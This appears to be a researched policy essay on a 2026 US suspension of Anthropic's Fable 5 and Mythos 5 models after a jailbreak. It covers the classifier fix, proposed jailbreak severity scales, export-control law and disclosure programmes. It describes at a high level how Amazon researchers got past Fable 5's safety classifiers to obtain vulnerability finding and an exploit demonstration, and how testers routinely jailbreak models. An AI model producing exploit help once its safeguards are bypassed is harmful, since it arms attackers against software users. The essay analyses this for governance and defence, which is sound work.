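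The available evidence favours Anthropic on the second point. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report on the jailbreak and told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report but was not paying her.

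Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers happened to find, though. Someone using the same technique on harder targets might have got more from Fable 5 than from a weaker model. Anthropic also later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It classed finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but classed developing exploits as high-risk and meant to block it. By those rules, Fable 5's safeguards should have stopped the exploit demonstration, even if a weaker model would have produced it too.

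Officials also disagreed about what would end the suspension. Sacks wanted a patch. Another official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Another source, in an Axios passage quoted by Willison (2026), thought the outcome might depend on an "attitude fix". Anthropic could patch a classifier but could not secure the government's networks, and it could not tell from the letter which of these problems it had to solve.

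### Restoration and the new classifier

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted any classifier.

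Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

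Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how Fable 5 would handle a different one.

The new classifier may have done very little to stop attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests from people doing routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic widened Fable 5's already large safety margin to address the government's concerns about work that the company considered ordinary defence.

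Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the department's order, though they may have reached that view only after the shutdown.

### Grading a jailbreak

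Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, it published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available,
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on,
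- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and prompting skill someone with the technique needs to turn it into an attack, and
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but they cannot lower it.

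The table applies these definitions to Amazon's bypass and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak. In the hypothetical case, someone posts a short text on a public forum that makes Fable 5 write working attacks on undiscovered flaws in many kinds of software, usually on the first try.

| Axis | Amazon's bypass, as Anthropic describes it | Amazon's bypass, as officials describe it | Invented universal jailbreak |
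|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since weaker models give the same output | High | Highest |
| Breadth | Limited | High | Highest |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly high | Fairly high | Highest |
| Discoverability | Low at first, higher after press coverage | Low at first, higher after press coverage | Highest |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | Probably high or critical | CJS-4 |

The dispute is almost entirely about the first row. The scale cannot settle it, but it shows that both sides need to test whether other available models can do the same work. Officials could have asked for that comparison before the shutdown.

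Anthropic illustrates the definition of capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to count additional harm, but it makes the least protected of the capable models the baseline for all the others. If a rival's model gives dangerous help freely, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 scores zero, and neither company has much reason to improve. A minimum standard for every developer, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, would address that problem better than a severity scale.

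Developers also have an interest in low scores for their own products. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. Its four axes differ slightly from those in Anthropic's draft: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the technique). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent.

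### What a regulator could enforce

Anthropic warned that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost every new release. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also calls a jailbreak-proof model an unattainable standard. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 documentation that the Institute found a jailbreak for single messages within hours and one for agent tasks within days, although Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one.

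A simple calculation shows why a rule against any jailbreak would fail. Suppose skilled people find a jailbreak in some model once per 10,000 hours of effort on average, at a constant rate. The chance that nobody finds one in T hours is

e^(−T/10,000).

Testers who spend 3,000 hours before release have a 74% chance of finding no jailbreak. After release, outsiders might spend 100,000 hours on a popular model, and the chance that they all fail is about 0.005%. A developer can therefore test honestly, find nothing and still face a jailbreak soon after launch, so the discovery alone is poor evidence that the developer was careless.

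Regulators could enforce duties that developers can meet, such as running a minimum set of defences, keeping a channel open for jailbreak reports and responding within a deadline that depends on severity. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the worst jailbreaks and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. An inspector can check promises like these, but a company could keep them all and still have a dangerous model on the market, so a government also needs the power to stop a release in the worst cases. Anthropic accepts this, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

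The best argument for what Commerce did is that it could not wait. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, officials should stop access first and judge the technical merits afterwards. That is persuasive for the first few days but less so with time, and Fable 5 stayed suspended for two weeks after Anthropic's technical staff first met officials at the department on 15 June.

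### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that the department often uses these letters to restrict chip sales to specific buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

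The legality of the order depends largely on whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might control. The model's parameters fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only some employees. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it is unclear whether that would justify blocking all other answers. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit under the law. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible on its face but the facts unclear.

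Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published after the letter became public, is more sceptical. Lutnick had cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet his order also covered people in Britain. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. But the department's rules exempt ordinary compiled software from this restriction, even though a determined engineer can recover the source code from it.

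A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the judge may never have to decide the main question.

### Due process

The order could be lawful and still have followed a poor procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for all.

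The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a grudge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), offers a more innocent explanation, which is that Anthropic kept describing its product as a munition and should have expected the government to believe it.

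A fairer procedure could still have been quick. Officials could have given Anthropic a written description of the flaw and a day or two to respond, run the same test on rival models, and set the order to expire unless they gave reasons for renewing it.

### Foreign users and lawful speech

Much of the harm fell on people who cannot vote in the United States. Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to trace every automated connection through which a foreign employee's request might reach a restricted model. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, possibly including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

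Foreign customers who fear another shutdown have a reason to move to open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely. Those models have the weakest safeguards, so frequent suspensions could leave more people using systems that are easier to misuse.

The order applied to the whole model, so it blocked lawful questions about history and medicine along with dangerous ones about hacking. None of the reported conditions for lifting it concerned political speech. Still, Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant only security, but the phrase could cover much more.

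The law offers some protection. Harvard Law Review points to exceptions for widely distributed software in the export rules and for "informational materials" in sanctions law, both of which reflect the constitutional protection of free access to information. Legion Legaltech argued that Fable and its answers are such materials. Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court. An official who can shut down a company's main product by private letter may need only to hint that its political answers should change. If the company then used hidden restrictions, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5, users would have no way to find out. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the power to a short list of grave harms and requiring officials to publish each order.

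### What followed

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, went through a similar process without a formal order. The company first limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request, then released it generally in July. Sobhan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The executive order's scheme is still formally voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

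Anthropic committed to giving government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to help the testers. It also committed to notifying officials of significant jailbreaks, sharing the resulting fixes for testing, and providing computing power for government research. Early access alone may not prevent another dispute, since the US government had helped red-team Fable 5 before its launch.

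The company also opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises the programme for letting anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and share it with other affected developers. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

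In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the CVSS scale that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that ratings depend on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.
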